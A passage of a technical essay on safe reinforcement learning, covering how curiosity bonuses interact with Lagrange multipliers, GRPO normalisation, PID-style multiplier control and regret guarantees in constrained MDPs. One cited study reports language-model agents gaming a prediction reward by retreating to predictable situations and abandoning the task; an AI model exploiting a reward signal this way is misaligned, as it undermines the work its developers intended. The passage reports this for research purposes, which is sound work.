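With the factor w, reward and cost influence the policy equally at λ = 1, whatever their units. When the budget binds at the optimum, the reward gradient equals the cost gradient multiplied by λ*, or ∇J_r = λ*∇J_c, so the ratio of their lengths is λ*. Since w already accounts for this ratio, the multiplier should settle near 1.

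This was tested on a robot navigation task with a cost limit of 25, with all rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. Without w, the three learning curves differed greatly, and the multiplier in the run with the largest rewards had still not reached its full value when training ended. Using w made the curves nearly identical. Tests with a four-legged robot gave similar results. An alternative version of w, which compared how far the policy would move if it followed only the reward or only the cost, also worked, but less uniformly.

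None of these runs had a curiosity bonus, but the method extends to one if w uses the gradient of J_r + βJ_i. Suppose the agent in the three-route example chooses only between the shortcut and the best safe route. Without a bonus, each extra unit of probability on the shortcut adds 3 − 1 = 2 to the return and 1 to the cost, so w = 2. With β = 1, it adds 7 − 2 = 5 to the return including the bonus, so w = 5. The multiplier settles at 1 in both cases, and a cap of 4 would be harmless. If the designer left the bonus out of w, w would be 3 (the shortcut's task reward minus the corridor's), and the multiplier would have to reach 5/3.

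However, this approach has a weakness when rewards are sparse. The cost term's length is u‖∇J_r‖, which can never exceed the length of the reward gradient. An agent that has found no reward has a reward gradient close to zero, so it gets almost no push away from danger, however far it is over budget and however high λ climbs. If w includes a bonus, this problem doesn't appear until the bonus fades. It would not have appeared in the navigation tasks, because they give a small reward for any progress towards the goal. A lower limit on w should be enough to prevent the problem.

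### Fixing the size of the bonus

A designer can keep the bonus at a known size instead of adjusting the multiplier to it. Burda and colleagues divide their bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the total bonus the agent collects. They then weight the task reward by 2 and the bonus by 1, which amounts to β = 1/2. They could use the same coefficients for six Atari games because the division removes differences in scale.

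This makes β mean roughly the same thing across environments, but it does not give the i_max that the ceiling on λ* requires, because a standard deviation describes typical values and a curiosity bonus is largest in rare states. Burda and colleagues clip task rewards to between −1 and 1 but do not clip the bonus. Clipping both would make sense in a CMDP, because otherwise a single very novel and dangerous state could be worth entering at any λ below the cap.

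The method that Yang and colleagues propose, PCPO, ties the weight of its bonus to the size of the main objective:

bonus weight = ω G_max / (I_max + ε)

G_max and I_max are the largest values of the objective and the bonus, ω is a fraction the designer chooses, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weighted bonus is at most a fraction ω of the largest objective value.

For a curiosity bonus, with r_max in place of G_max, the rule sets βi_max = ωr_max. The ceiling on λ* then grows by a factor of 1 + ω. A designer who has already capped the multiplier at twice the ceiling for the task reward can therefore use any ω below 1 without changing the cap. In the three-route example, ω = 1/2 gives β = 0.375 and λ* = 3.5, so even the cap of 4 is high enough.

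The designer must know r_max for this to work. If the agent estimates r_max from experience, G_max is 0 until it first finds a reward, so it gets no bonus while it needs one to explore.

PCPO's own bonus is not a curiosity bonus. It depends on how close the policy is to its budget and on how much an action's expected cost differs from the policy's average:

I = sigmoid(α(δ + g)) × softmax(b|A_c| / ((1 − γ) max(−g, ε)))

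Here g is the predicted cost minus the budget, and α, δ and b are constants. With the default α = 0.3 and a δ near zero, the sigmoid is about 0.05 when the policy is 10 units under budget, 0.5 at the budget and 0.95 when the policy is 10 units over. So the bonus is weak when the policy is well under budget and strong when it is over. Yang and colleagues write that the bonus applies only when the policy is moving towards lower cost. But the formula takes the absolute value of A_c, so on its own it would reward unusually dangerous actions as much as unusually careful ones. The method therefore depends on enforcing that condition separately.

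PCPO has no learned multiplier. Like ActSafe, it uses a logarithmic barrier, but its penalty becomes linear near and beyond the budget, with slope τ (20 by default). The penalty's slope plays the role of λ, so τ acts as a cap on λ. If the bonus is large enough to push λ* above τ, the policy will exceed its budget.

Over six random seeds on each of six simulated robot tasks, PCPO had the highest average return of the five methods, and its final average costs were below the budget. It was also fairly insensitive to ω. But the best α varied with the task and even the random seed, and the researchers tuned it for each setting. The tasks also rewarded the robots for moving, so the results give little information about sparse rewards.

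### Combining signals before normalising them

Normalisation can change the balance between bonus and cost even when the designer has chosen both weights carefully. The problem is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method used mainly to train language models. GRPO samples a group of attempts from the same starting point, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It uses the result as the advantage, so it doesn't need a critic.

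With a bonus and a cost, there are two ways to do this. The designer can combine the signals into S = r + βi − λc for each attempt and normalise S, or normalise r, i and c separately and then combine them. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compare the two for rewards and costs, without a bonus. When the combining comes first, the effective coefficient on the standardised cost is:

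λσ_c / σ_S

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the cost within the group and σ_S that of the combined score. Everything that enters S affects σ_S, so a change in one weight changes the coefficients on all the other signals.

Suppose r, i and c are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. Then σ_S = √(1 + β² + λ²), and the coefficients are:

| β | λ | Task reward | Bonus | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
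| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

At λ = 1, the coefficient on cost is 1/√2 = 0.71 without a bonus and 1/√11 = 0.30 with β = 3. The squares of the coefficients in each row add up to 1, so raising β reduces the coefficients on the other signals. To restore the coefficient on cost to 0.71 with β = 3, λ would have to rise to √10, or about 3.2.

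Within a single group, this coupling doesn't change the relative weights of reward and constraints. The shared denominator drops out of every ratio, so cost still counts λ times as much as task reward in each row of the table. Girgis and colleagues' description of the coupling as changing those weights is therefore not quite accurate within a group. The weights do change between groups, because each group has its own σ_S. The penalty is weakest where the agent is exploring most, since a collision counts for 0.30 in a group whose attempts differ greatly in novelty and 0.71 in a group of equally familiar attempts.

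Normalising each signal separately fixes the coefficient on cost at λ, whatever β is, but λ then applies to each standard deviation of cost instead of each unit. In a group of 16 attempts with one collision, that collision lies 3.9 standard deviations above the average. With eight collisions, each lies only 1 standard deviation above it. The method therefore penalises rare violations more heavily than common ones, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly. If all 16 attempts collide, the cost has no spread, so the agent learns nothing about safety from the group, at any λ and with either order of normalisation.

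Neither order helps when novelty and danger are positively correlated. Assuming cost is uncorrelated with task reward, if i and c each have unit standard deviation, their correlation is 0.5 and β = 3, then λ must exceed 1.5 before the combined score favours lower-cost attempts. Below that, the score still tends to rise with cost, though less steeply than it would without the penalty.

### Results with separate normalisation

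Girgis and colleagues tested the two orders in a 10 × 10 gridworld with a sparse reward at the goal. The agent was supposed to avoid lava, which covered a fifth of the tiles, and keep its battery charged, violating each constraint no more than 1% of the time. With separate normalisation, violations rose towards the 1% limit as the multipliers adjusted. With combined normalisation, violations dropped almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. The multipliers' effective weights were larger and noisier, and at one point the weights on lava and the goal changed places. In this case coupling made the agent too cautious. A large bonus would have the opposite effect, since it increases σ_S without adding to the penalty.

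The researchers also fine-tuned a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to drive, with a target of 99% compliance on each of three safety rules. The car stayed within the drivable area in 88.7% of ordinary scenes under combined normalisation and 92.8% under separate normalisation. Both missed the target, even though the multiplier for this rule rose almost to its maximum under combined normalisation, but separate normalisation responded much faster. On school mathematics problems, where the objective was short answers and the constraint was correctness, separate normalisation raised accuracy at all three model sizes, from 73.1% to 88.7% for the largest. An ordinary multiplier method with a critic reached 89.1% at that size, so separate normalisation mainly fixes a problem with GRPO.

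*SafeDojo* (2026) uses this repair for robot arms that act on camera images and spoken-style instructions. The policy trains inside a learned video model, which predicts what each sequence of actions would look like, and two other networks estimate task success and the probability of hitting an obstacle. The advantage is the reward minus λ times the cost, with both standardised over groups of 16 imagined attempts. Both signals have unit spread, so they have equal influence when λ = 1. With a budget of 0.2 and a dual step size of 0.05, λ reaches 1 after 25 updates if the agent always collides. On the benchmark's standard level, the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than for the best competing method. The whole system produced that gain, so it is only weak evidence for the normalisation.

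### When a nearly exhausted bonus stays at full strength

Separate normalisation also has a drawback when one of the signals should fade. Suppose three attempts earn bonuses of 1, 2 and 3 early in training, and 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 later, when the agent has seen almost everything. Standardisation turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the bonus influences the policy as much as before even though it is a thousand times smaller.

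Combining first prevents this as long as the attempts differ in task reward or cost, because those differences keep σ_S large. With sparse rewards they often do not. If every attempt in a group fails and none is unsafe, the bonus is the only thing that varies. Then σ_S = βσ_i, and the normalised score is:

β(i − ī) / (βσ_i) = (i − ī) / σ_i

where ī is the group's average bonus. The coefficient β has cancelled. Making it ten times smaller would not change the update.

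*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports that a bonus can have severe consequences even when it looks too small to matter. The study covered 74 training set-ups for language-model agents, which predicted their next observation at every step and earned a small extra reward when the predictions improved. In a text-based household game, a successful episode earned a reward of 10, while the prediction reward could add or subtract at most 0.1 over the whole episode.

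Every run that kept this reward under standard GRPO normalisation on the household game collapsed. With a 4-billion-parameter model, success fell to 1.0%, against 49.5% without the prediction reward. The agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and accomplishing nothing, because they had learned to stay in predictable situations. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The normalised advantages in groups where every attempt failed reached between ±7.2 and ±9.1, with no trend, and all three runs finished at 1% or below. (These values are so large because the software normalised over up to 200 individual steps at once instead of four attempts.)

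Changes to the normalisation made the difference:

| Training set-up | Success at the end of training |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward, standard normalisation | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, standard normalisation | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, groups where every attempt failed left out | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, mean subtracted but no division | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, mean subtracted but no division | 52.6% |

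Removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse. The last two rows also suggest that the prediction reward did not help, even once it was harmless. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

Wang also normalised the prediction reward separately and capped its contribution. Neither of the two runs collapsed, but they reached 27.9% and 32.1% in the final evaluation, both below matching runs without the reward. The reward contributed about 0.07 to the advantage in these runs, less than the 0.098 in the harmless version without division. A small weight therefore doesn't prevent harm if the normaliser keeps scaling up a signal that should shrink.

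This reward is almost the opposite of a curiosity bonus, because it rewards accurate predictions rather than errors. A curious agent would not retreat to predictable places, and it might even benefit from extra weight on novelty while every attempt is failing. The study also had no safety cost. But β cancels because of the algebra alone, so it cancels for any bonus that is the only thing varying within a group. Lowering β to make a curious agent more cautious may therefore have no effect.

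The simplest way to let a bonus fade is to divide it by a scale that does not shrink with it. If the bonus has a standard deviation of 4 in the first 1,000 episodes and 0.4 in the next 1,000, around the same average, the standard deviation over all 2,000 is about 2.8. Dividing by 2.8 gives the later bonus a normalised spread of 0.14, whereas dividing by the standard deviation of recent episodes alone would bring it back to 1. Freezing the scale after the first 1,000 episodes would be better still, giving 0.1. For the combined score, a larger constant in the denominator has a similar effect. GRPO software typically adds about 0.000001 to the standard deviation. With that constant, a weighted bonus with a spread of 0.01 would have a normalised spread of about 1, but adding 0.1 instead would reduce this to 0.09.

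### What to log

The average reward and cost would not reveal most of these failures. The following measurements would, and a designer can compute all of them from data the algorithm already has:

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| λ, next to its cap and the measured cost | λ sits at the cap while cost is over budget, so the cap is below λ* |
| Average, spread and maximum of the bonus before normalisation | The raw bonus has almost vanished but the normalised one has not, or the maximum exceeds the i_max used to set the cap |
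| Effective coefficient on cost, λσ_c/σ_S, in each group | It falls when the bonus becomes more variable, although λ has not changed |
| Correlation between bonus and cost, q | λσ_c is smaller than βqσ_i, so the bonus outweighs the penalty |
| Lengths of the reward, bonus and cost gradients | The reward and bonus gradients are near zero while the agent is over budget |
| Share of groups in which neither task reward nor cost varies | A high share means that β has little control over the bonus |

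Recording the spreads during training is important. Wang logged only batch averages, so could not work out afterwards how much of the variation in each batch came from the prediction reward. The share of groups in which every attempt failed was more informative. In one run it rose to 100% and stayed there as success fell to zero.

Wang also built an alarm that goes off when the agent's actions have become less random, its predictions are at least 95% accurate and its episodes nearly reach the time limit. On three collapses not used to set these thresholds, the alarm went off 73, 53 and 13 training steps early, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. The prediction test would have to change for a curiosity bonus, because a curious agent that has stopped making progress may keep making wrong predictions.

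## What a fading bonus does to the multiplier updates

In the three-route example, the optimal multiplier λ* is 5 while the bonus weight β is 1, and falls to 2 once the bonus is gone. The dual update changes λ only in response to measured cost, so λ lags behind λ* whether it has to rise or fall. The agent exceeds its budget while λ is too low and leaves some of the budget unused while λ is too high.

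### The price of moving λ

After each episode, the dual update adds η(J_c − d) to λ. If λ never hits zero, then K updates add up to:

λ_K − λ_0 = η Σ_k (J_c(π_k) − d)

The sum on the right is the total cost above budget. Raising λ by Δ therefore takes Δ/η units of excess cost, and lowering it by Δ takes the same amount of unused budget. No choice of policy can avoid this. (If λ does hit zero, the update stops it from going lower, and (λ_K − λ_0)/η is then an upper limit on the total excess.)

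Suppose the agent has settled at λ = 2 without a bonus, η = 0.1, and β then jumps to 1. The agent always takes the route with the highest score at the current λ. The shortcut scores 7 − λ and the corridor scores 2, so the agent takes the shortcut in every episode until λ reaches 5. Each of these episodes has a cost of 1, which is 0.8 over budget and raises λ by 0.08.

When the bonus vanishes, the shortcut scores 3 − 5 = −2 and the known route scores 1, so the agent takes the known route every time. That route has zero cost, and λ falls by only 0.02 per episode.

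| Phase | Length | Route | λ | Total cost against budget | Task reward against the best policy within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus appears | 38 episodes | Shortcut | 2 to 5 | 30 over | 60 more |
| Bonus stays | As long as the designer likes | Shortcut one time in five, otherwise corridor | About 5 | On budget | 0.8 less per episode |
| Bonus vanishes | 150 episodes | Known route | 5 to 2 | 30 under | 60 less |

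A designer who stopped training 100 episodes after the bonus ended would deploy a policy that never takes the shortcut. That policy would earn 1 per episode instead of 1.4, and nothing in the cost curve would look wrong.

λ takes four times as long to fall as to climb because of the budget. Cost cannot go below zero, so λ can fall by at most ηd per update, but here it can rise by up to η(1 − d). With a budget of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the climb would take 32 episodes and the fall 600. With a budget of zero, λ could never fall. So the problem is worst for the tight budgets that a safety-minded designer is likely to choose.

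### Gradual fading

Real bonuses usually fade over many episodes. The total unused budget is still 30 units, because λ has to fall by 3, but a slow fade spreads it over more episodes. If β falls linearly to zero over N episodes, λ* falls by at most 4/N per episode, so λ can track λ* whenever N is 200 or more. With a fade over 1,500 episodes, the agent would use an average of 0.18 of its 0.2 budget per episode, a shortfall that hardly matters.

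However, the slow fade reduces task reward. For the first 750 of those episodes, β is above 1/2 and the agent prefers the corridor to the known route. Over the whole fade, it earns about 670 less task reward than the best policy within budget, compared with 60 less after an abrupt end. Cutting β to just under 1/2 at once and fading it slowly from there would reduce the loss to 60, but a designer will seldom know that threshold.

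A short-lived bonus does less damage, because λ has less time to climb. If the bonus in the example lasted only ten episodes, λ would reach 2.8, the agent would go 8 units over budget, and recovery would take 40 episodes.

All of this assumes that the bonus fades on a schedule. Most curiosity bonuses instead fade as the agent visits states, which disturbs the multiplier less. Suppose the shortcut's bonus is 4/√N and the corridor's is 2/√N, where N counts the agent's trips along that route, and β stays at 1. Each trip through the shortcut now raises λ and shrinks the shortcut's bonus. Starting from λ = 2, the multiplier peaks at about 3.1 after 20 episodes, with 11 units of excess cost. After that, the agent never avoids the shortcut for more than about six episodes in a row. The shortcut's bonus can't shrink while the agent avoids the shortcut, so λ* never gets far below λ.

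A fading bonus is therefore a concern only when it falls without visits. A designer may lower β on a schedule or switch the bonus off between phases. A prediction-error bonus can also fall in places the agent has not revisited, because its network generalises from similar places.

λ* also depends on when the agent finds the shortcut's reward of 3. Before then, the agent values the shortcut at 4 and the corridor at 2, so λ* is 2. Once the agent has found the reward and the bonus has gone, λ* is 2 again. It is 5 only while the agent has found the reward and still receives the bonus. If the bonus vanished just as the agent found the reward, λ* would stay at 2.

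### The multiplier as a controller

So far the policy has responded to λ instantly. A neural network needs many updates to change its behaviour, so suppose the policy lags 20 episodes behind λ while β stays at 1. When λ passes 5, the agent keeps taking the shortcut for another 20 episodes, which raises λ to 6.6. It then spends 100 episodes in the corridor while λ falls to 4.6, and returns to the shortcut for 25 episodes. This cycle repeats forever, with an average cost of exactly 0.2.

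Stooke and colleagues explain such cycles by treating λ as the output of a controller, a device like a thermostat that adjusts an input to keep a measurement at its target. The usual dual update is integral control, so λ depends on the accumulated error. It rises while cost is over budget and peaks when cost has fallen back to the budget. In a smooth oscillation, that is a quarter of a cycle after cost peaks. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr, in which the policy and the multiplier together behave like a weight on a spring. The accumulated violation pulls the weight back towards the constraint, and with too little friction the weight swings past the constraint.

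Their remedy adds two terms to the rule:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_c − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_c − J_c,prev))

Here I is the running total of J_c − d, kept at or above zero, and J_c,prev is the previous cost. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the usual update with η = K_I. The proportional term, K_P(J_c − d), responds immediately to a violation and disappears once the cost is back at the budget, so it adds friction in the spring analogy. The derivative term responds to rising cost even before the agent reaches its budget, and the inner max makes the term zero when cost falls.

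The proportional term does not change how much excess cost a lasting bonus requires. When cost is steady and on budget, the two new terms are zero and λ equals K_I I, so the running total must still have grown by Δ/K_I. The proportional term makes the excess build up more slowly. Suppose a smoother policy's cost exceeds the budget by 0.2 for every unit by which λ is below λ*. When β jumps to 1, this agent goes about 19 units over budget in the first 50 episodes with K_I = 0.1 alone, and about 15 with K_P = 2.5 added. Both totals approach 30 if the bonus stays. If the bonus ends after 50 episodes, the agent with the proportional term has gone less over budget and its λ has less far to fall.

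### How well the extra terms work

Stooke and colleagues tested their rule in Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. With the usual update, cost oscillated or overshot in most environments. On a button task with a four-legged robot, setting K_P to 1 removed the oscillations at four cost limits from 50 to 200. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

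A larger K_I also shrank the oscillations and eventually eliminated them, but the robots then earned less reward. At K_I = 0.1, λ jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, which seems to have disrupted learning of the task. With a proportional term, the researchers could keep K_I moderate and still control the cost. The term reduced the total cost above the limit during training for every K_I below 0.1, in all four environments where they measured this total.

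These robots had no curiosity bonus, but Stooke and colleagues mention that the pressure reward puts on cost can change as the agent learns. A fading bonus is a clear example of this.

Later results are less encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual update with a proportional-integral one on four navigation tasks, using ten random seeds each. The usual update oscillated. The proportional-integral update was smoother but not always safer. It had fewer violations on two tasks and more on a third, and on the fourth it never reached the cost limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the extra terms shift the stability problem to the choice of gains.

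They tried only one set of gains, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001, against a step size of 0.035 for the usual update. Under the rules as Spoor and colleagues write them, raising λ by 1 takes about 29 units of excess cost with the usual update and 10,000 through the controller's integral term. So the experiment compares a fast multiplier with a very slow one at least as much as it compares two kinds of control.

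Their other main finding is that a learned multiplier did as well as a tuned fixed one on two tasks and better on the other two. To choose the fixed value, they trained agents with 25 multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and picked the one at which the cost met the limit. They attribute the learned multiplier's better results to the different path that learning took. A λ that differs from λ* for part of training is therefore not always harmful. It might even help exploration if it is low while the agent is still learning what the costly states are good for.

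*Saute RL* (2022) also reports no significant difference between the two kinds of update, even after a lot of tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the mean cost was 13.7 with the extra control terms and 16.7 without them, but the cost in the worst 1% of episodes was at least 83 with them and 64 without.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* attributes the oscillations that remain under both rules to delay and sensitivity to gains. It uses active disturbance rejection control, which estimates the disturbance pushing the measurement off target and cancels it. In the best cases, the paper reports 74% fewer violations and 67% lower average cost. The approach suits a fading bonus in principle, because the controller could correct for a change in the pressure on cost without identifying the cause.

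### Changing the step size or resetting λ

A larger η reduces the delay, but beyond a certain point it only adds noise. With η = 1 and a policy that adapts instantly, the agent in the three-route example goes only 3 units over budget when the bonus appears, and λ recovers in 15 episodes when the bonus vanishes. If the policy lags by 20 episodes, the agent goes another 16 units over budget while the policy catches up, whatever η is.

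Using a larger step size when λ is falling would speed up its slow decline but break the budget. If λ rises with η = 0.1 and falls with η = 0.4, a shortcut raises it by 0.08 and a safe episode lowers it by 0.08. These updates balance when the agent takes the shortcut in half of all episodes, which incurs two and a half times the budgeted cost.

If the designer switches the bonus off at a known moment, resetting λ at the same time is more promising. In the example, the best value is 2, which would leave the agent with no loss. Resetting to 0 avoids the 150 overcautious episodes, but the agent takes the shortcut 25 times in a row while λ rises again, and goes 20 units over budget. Saving λ before the bonus starts and restoring it afterwards works only if the agent has learned nothing important in between. If the agent did not know about the shortcut's reward before the bonus, λ would have been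 0, so restoring it would be no better than resetting to 0.

A designer who trains separate critics for task reward, bonus and cost can use them to estimate the new λ. Switching from the known route to the shortcut adds 2 units of task reward and 1 unit of cost, so λ = 2. The estimate will be rough in a larger problem, but it only has to be closer to the correct value than the old λ is.

Two designs from earlier sections reduce the need for any of this. The first scales the cost gradient to match the combined gradient of reward and bonus, which keeps λ* near 1 throughout. The second is the barrier in ActSafe, which carries no accumulated value across the phase switch.

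### Violations that cancel

Over the climb and the fall together, the agent in the example goes 30 units over budget and then 30 under. Its task reward is 60 above that of the best policy within budget and then 60 below. Both differences cancel, so by the usual theoretical measures the agent has no total violation and no total loss of reward.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call these measures weak regret. Regret is the reward an agent has lost, over all its episodes, compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraints. The weak version adds up the shortfalls and the violations with their signs, so a very cautious episode can make up for a dangerous one. Strong regret counts only the episodes that fall short or exceed the budget:

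strong violation = Σ_k max(0, J_c(π_k) − d)

For the climb and fall, this is 30. Müller and colleagues point out that overly safe driving in one episode does not undo a crash in the one before. They also show that the cancellation occurs when the algorithms run, not only in the proofs. Ordinary multiplier methods oscillate around the solution, and only their average converges.

Their own algorithm damps both sides. It rewards the policy for some randomness and makes λ leak towards zero:

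λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_c − d))

They also cap λ and set τ to a small constant suited to the planned number of episodes. This was the first efficient multiplier method proven to have strong regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average violation per episode therefore goes to zero, even when slack in some episodes isn't allowed to offset violations in others. In their experiments on small problems, the method without the damping terms did not achieve this.

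The leak would also speed up recovery from a bonus. With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.04, λ falls from 5 to 2 in 89 episodes instead of 150. But with the leak, λ stays constant only when cost exceeds the budget by τλ, so without a bonus the agent settles at a cost of 0.28 instead of 0.2. In the theory, τ shrinks as training gets longer, which removes the excess but also most of the speed-up. The proof assumes a fixed reward distribution, so it does not cover a fading bonus.

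### Guarantees for changing rewards

Other theorists allow the reward to change. In their strictest setting, called adversarial, the reward function in each episode can be anything within a fixed range, including whatever is worst for the agent. A scheduled bonus is a much milder change, so an algorithm that works in this setting should also work with the bonus.

Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss*, let the reward vary arbitrarily while costs come from a fixed distribution. The agent does not know how its actions affect the next state, so it keeps a set of plausible models and plans with the most favourable one. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes, both regret and total violation are at most about HS√(AK), up to logarithmic factors, so their averages per episode shrink like 1/√K. Regret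 is measured against the best single policy for the whole run, and episodes that stay under the cost limit can offset violations in others.

The guarantee for adversarial rewards does not hold if the costs are adversarial too, because Qiu and colleagues cite counterexamples in which no algorithm can bring both average regret and average constraint violation to zero. A curiosity bonus in the reward does not change the costs, so it does not make them adversarial.

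*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) gives one algorithm that works without prior knowledge of whether costs come from a fixed distribution or are adversarial. In the first case, regret and violation grow like √K if the Slater margin is large enough and like K^(3/4) otherwise. In the second, the algorithm still controls the violations but guarantees only a fraction of the best reward.

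With one constraint and one step per episode, the better guarantee requires a margin of at least √20/K^(1/8). The three-route example has a margin of 0.2, so the guarantee would apply only after about 62 billion episodes.

Germano and colleagues keep λ bounded by making both the policy learner and the multiplier perform well over every stretch of consecutive episodes, not just over the whole run. A policy that performs well over a stretch in which λ is high must have reduced its costs there, which brings λ back down.

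*Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) allows a large state space, as long as the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of m known features. The constraint is fixed and known. The Slater condition must hold, but the agent need not know the margin. When m is large enough, regret and violation are both about m√(H³K), and no algorithm can achieve much lower regret.

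Yu and colleagues also explain that the standard proof fails when rewards change because it relies on a single λ* for the whole run, whereas each episode now has its own. They use a leaky multiplier instead, and show that the leak pulls λ down on average whenever it gets large. This helps because, by the excess-cost identity, keeping λ bounded limits the total excess. Without a leak, if λ starts at 0 and never exceeds 5, the total excess over the run is at most 5/η. With 10,000 episodes and η = 0.01, that is 500 units, or 0.05 per episode. The leak adds a little to this limit, and the proof has to account for it.

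A single best policy is an odd standard when the best policy changes during the run. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) instead compares the agent with the best policy for each episode. It allows rewards, costs and transitions to change, but the designer must know in advance a limit on the total change, and either a Slater margin that holds in every episode or how much the constraint changes within each stretch of training. With the Slater margin and a finite table of states, total regret and violation over K episodes grow like K^(2/3), so halving the per-episode average takes eight times as many episodes. Here too, episodes that satisfy the constraint with room to spare can offset episodes that violate it.

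A fading bonus fits these conditions quite well. It leaves the constraint unchanged, and if it only ever falls, its total change equals its initial size, however long the fade takes. In the three-route example, the best policy changes only once, when β passes 1/2 and the known route replaces the corridor.

The algorithm handles change by restarting at regular intervals. Each restart discards the old value estimates and resets the policy to random actions, but keeps λ. In the example, a random policy takes the shortcut a third of the time, so each restart begins over budget.

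The guarantee that best fits a fading bonus comes from a method with no multiplier. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, estimate the costs directly and choose each policy from those that appear to meet the budget. When rewards are arbitrary and costs are drawn from a fixed distribution, both regret and strong violation grow like √K, even without a Slater margin. An agent of this kind that already knew the cost of the shortcut would take it one time in five from the first episode of the bonus, and would continue to do so after the bonus ended. The delay in the example therefore comes from learning the multiplier, not from CMDPs as such. But after each episode the method has to solve an optimisation problem over every combination of state, action and next state, so it is practical only for small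 problems.

### Where a curiosity bonus departs from the theory

Even the adversarial theorems do not fully cover curiosity bonuses, first because a bonus depends on what the agent has done. Qiu and colleagues assume that rewards are independent of the random transitions, but visit counts depend on those transitions. Stradi and colleagues describe an adversary whose choices may depend on the agent's past actions, which is closer to how a curiosity bonus works.

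This dependence also makes low regret weak evidence that the agent explored well. In the theorems, the best fixed policy earns only the bonuses that remain after the agent's own visits. If the agent has already used up most of the bonus in the corridor, a policy that goes there earns little, although it might have earned a lot had it gone there first.

A related difficulty is that Qiu et al., Germano et al. and Yu et al. assume the agent sees the entire reward function after each episode. This is reasonable for the bonus, which the agent can compute for any state from its own counts, but not for a sparse task reward, because an agent that saw the rewards of states it had never visited would not need curiosity. The methods of Ding and Lavaei and of Stradi et al. require only the rewards along the agent's own path.

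The second gap is that these guarantees apply to r + βi, but the designer cares about r. In the example with β = 1, an agent could have no regret by Ding and Lavaei's measure and still lose 0.8 of task reward per episode.

The earlier limit on lost task reward carries over to a whole run, however, once regret is added to it. Because bonuses are never negative:

total task reward lost ≤ regret on r + βi + total weighted bonus collected

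The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the last term. With a constant bonus, the agent in the example collects 2.4 per episode indefinitely, so the average loss need not shrink. With a bonus of 1/√N(s), the total over K episodes is at most 2β√(SHK), because the bonus shrinks with each visit to the same state. With 100 states, 10 steps per episode and β = 1, that is at most 0.63 per episode over 10,000 episodes and 0.063 over a million. A prediction-error bonus has no such limit. With a noisy TV, the total can keep growing in proportion to K, and the inequality then guarantees nothing about the task.

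## Whether cost estimates need a bonus that lowers them

In the three-route example, the agent knew what each route cost. A real agent has to estimate costs from experience, and one unlucky accident can make it avoid a safe route permanently. Whether a curiosity bonus on the reward can lead it to try that route again depends on how the algorithm enforces the budget.

Suppose the budget d is 0.2, and the agent's default route earns a task reward of 1 at an expected cost of exactly 0.2. A bridge leads to a reward of 2. One crossing in ten ends in an accident with a cost of 1, so the bridge's expected cost is 0.1 and the agent would do best to cross it every time. But the agent has crossed only twice and had one accident, so it estimates the cost at 0.5. (Two crossings produce exactly one accident 18% of the time, so this is not a far-fetched case.)

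If the agent crosses the bridge with probability p, its estimated cost is 0.2 + 0.3p, which exceeds the budget for any p above zero. An agent that applies the constraint strictly to its estimates will never cross again, so it will never get the data that would correct the estimate. A reward bonus for the bridge can't change this, however large it is, because the bonus isn't part of the constraint. Earlier, this same property stopped a large bonus from loosening the budget, but here it keeps the agent off a route that is both safer and more rewarding.

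Subtracting a bonus from the cost estimate lets the agent cross the bridge again. After two visits, a count-based bonus is 1/√2, or 0.71, and subtracting it from the average cost of 0.5 gives −0.21, which is well within the budget. If the next three crossings are safe, which happens 73% of the time, the average falls to 0.2 and the agent no longer needs the bonus to cross.

The lockout happens only when the budget is tight. If the default route had a cost of 0.1, the agent could cross the bridge in one episode out of four without appearing to exceed the budget, and a reward bonus would give it a reason to do so. In the three-route example, the known route had zero cost, so the agent always had some budget left for an uncertain one.

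### One bonus used twice

The strongest general case for lowering cost estimates comes from learning theory. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, study an agent that starts out knowing neither the rewards, the costs nor the transition probabilities. Their algorithm OptCMDP-bonus computes one bonus b for each state and action and uses it in both places:

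r̃(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + b(s, a)

c̃(s, a) = c̄(s, a) − b(s, a)

Here r̄ and c̄ are the averages the agent has observed so far. (Efroni and colleagues describe the task as an objective cost to minimise, so they subtract b from both costs. Subtracting b from an objective cost is the same as adding it to a reward.)

The bonus combines two kinds of uncertainty:

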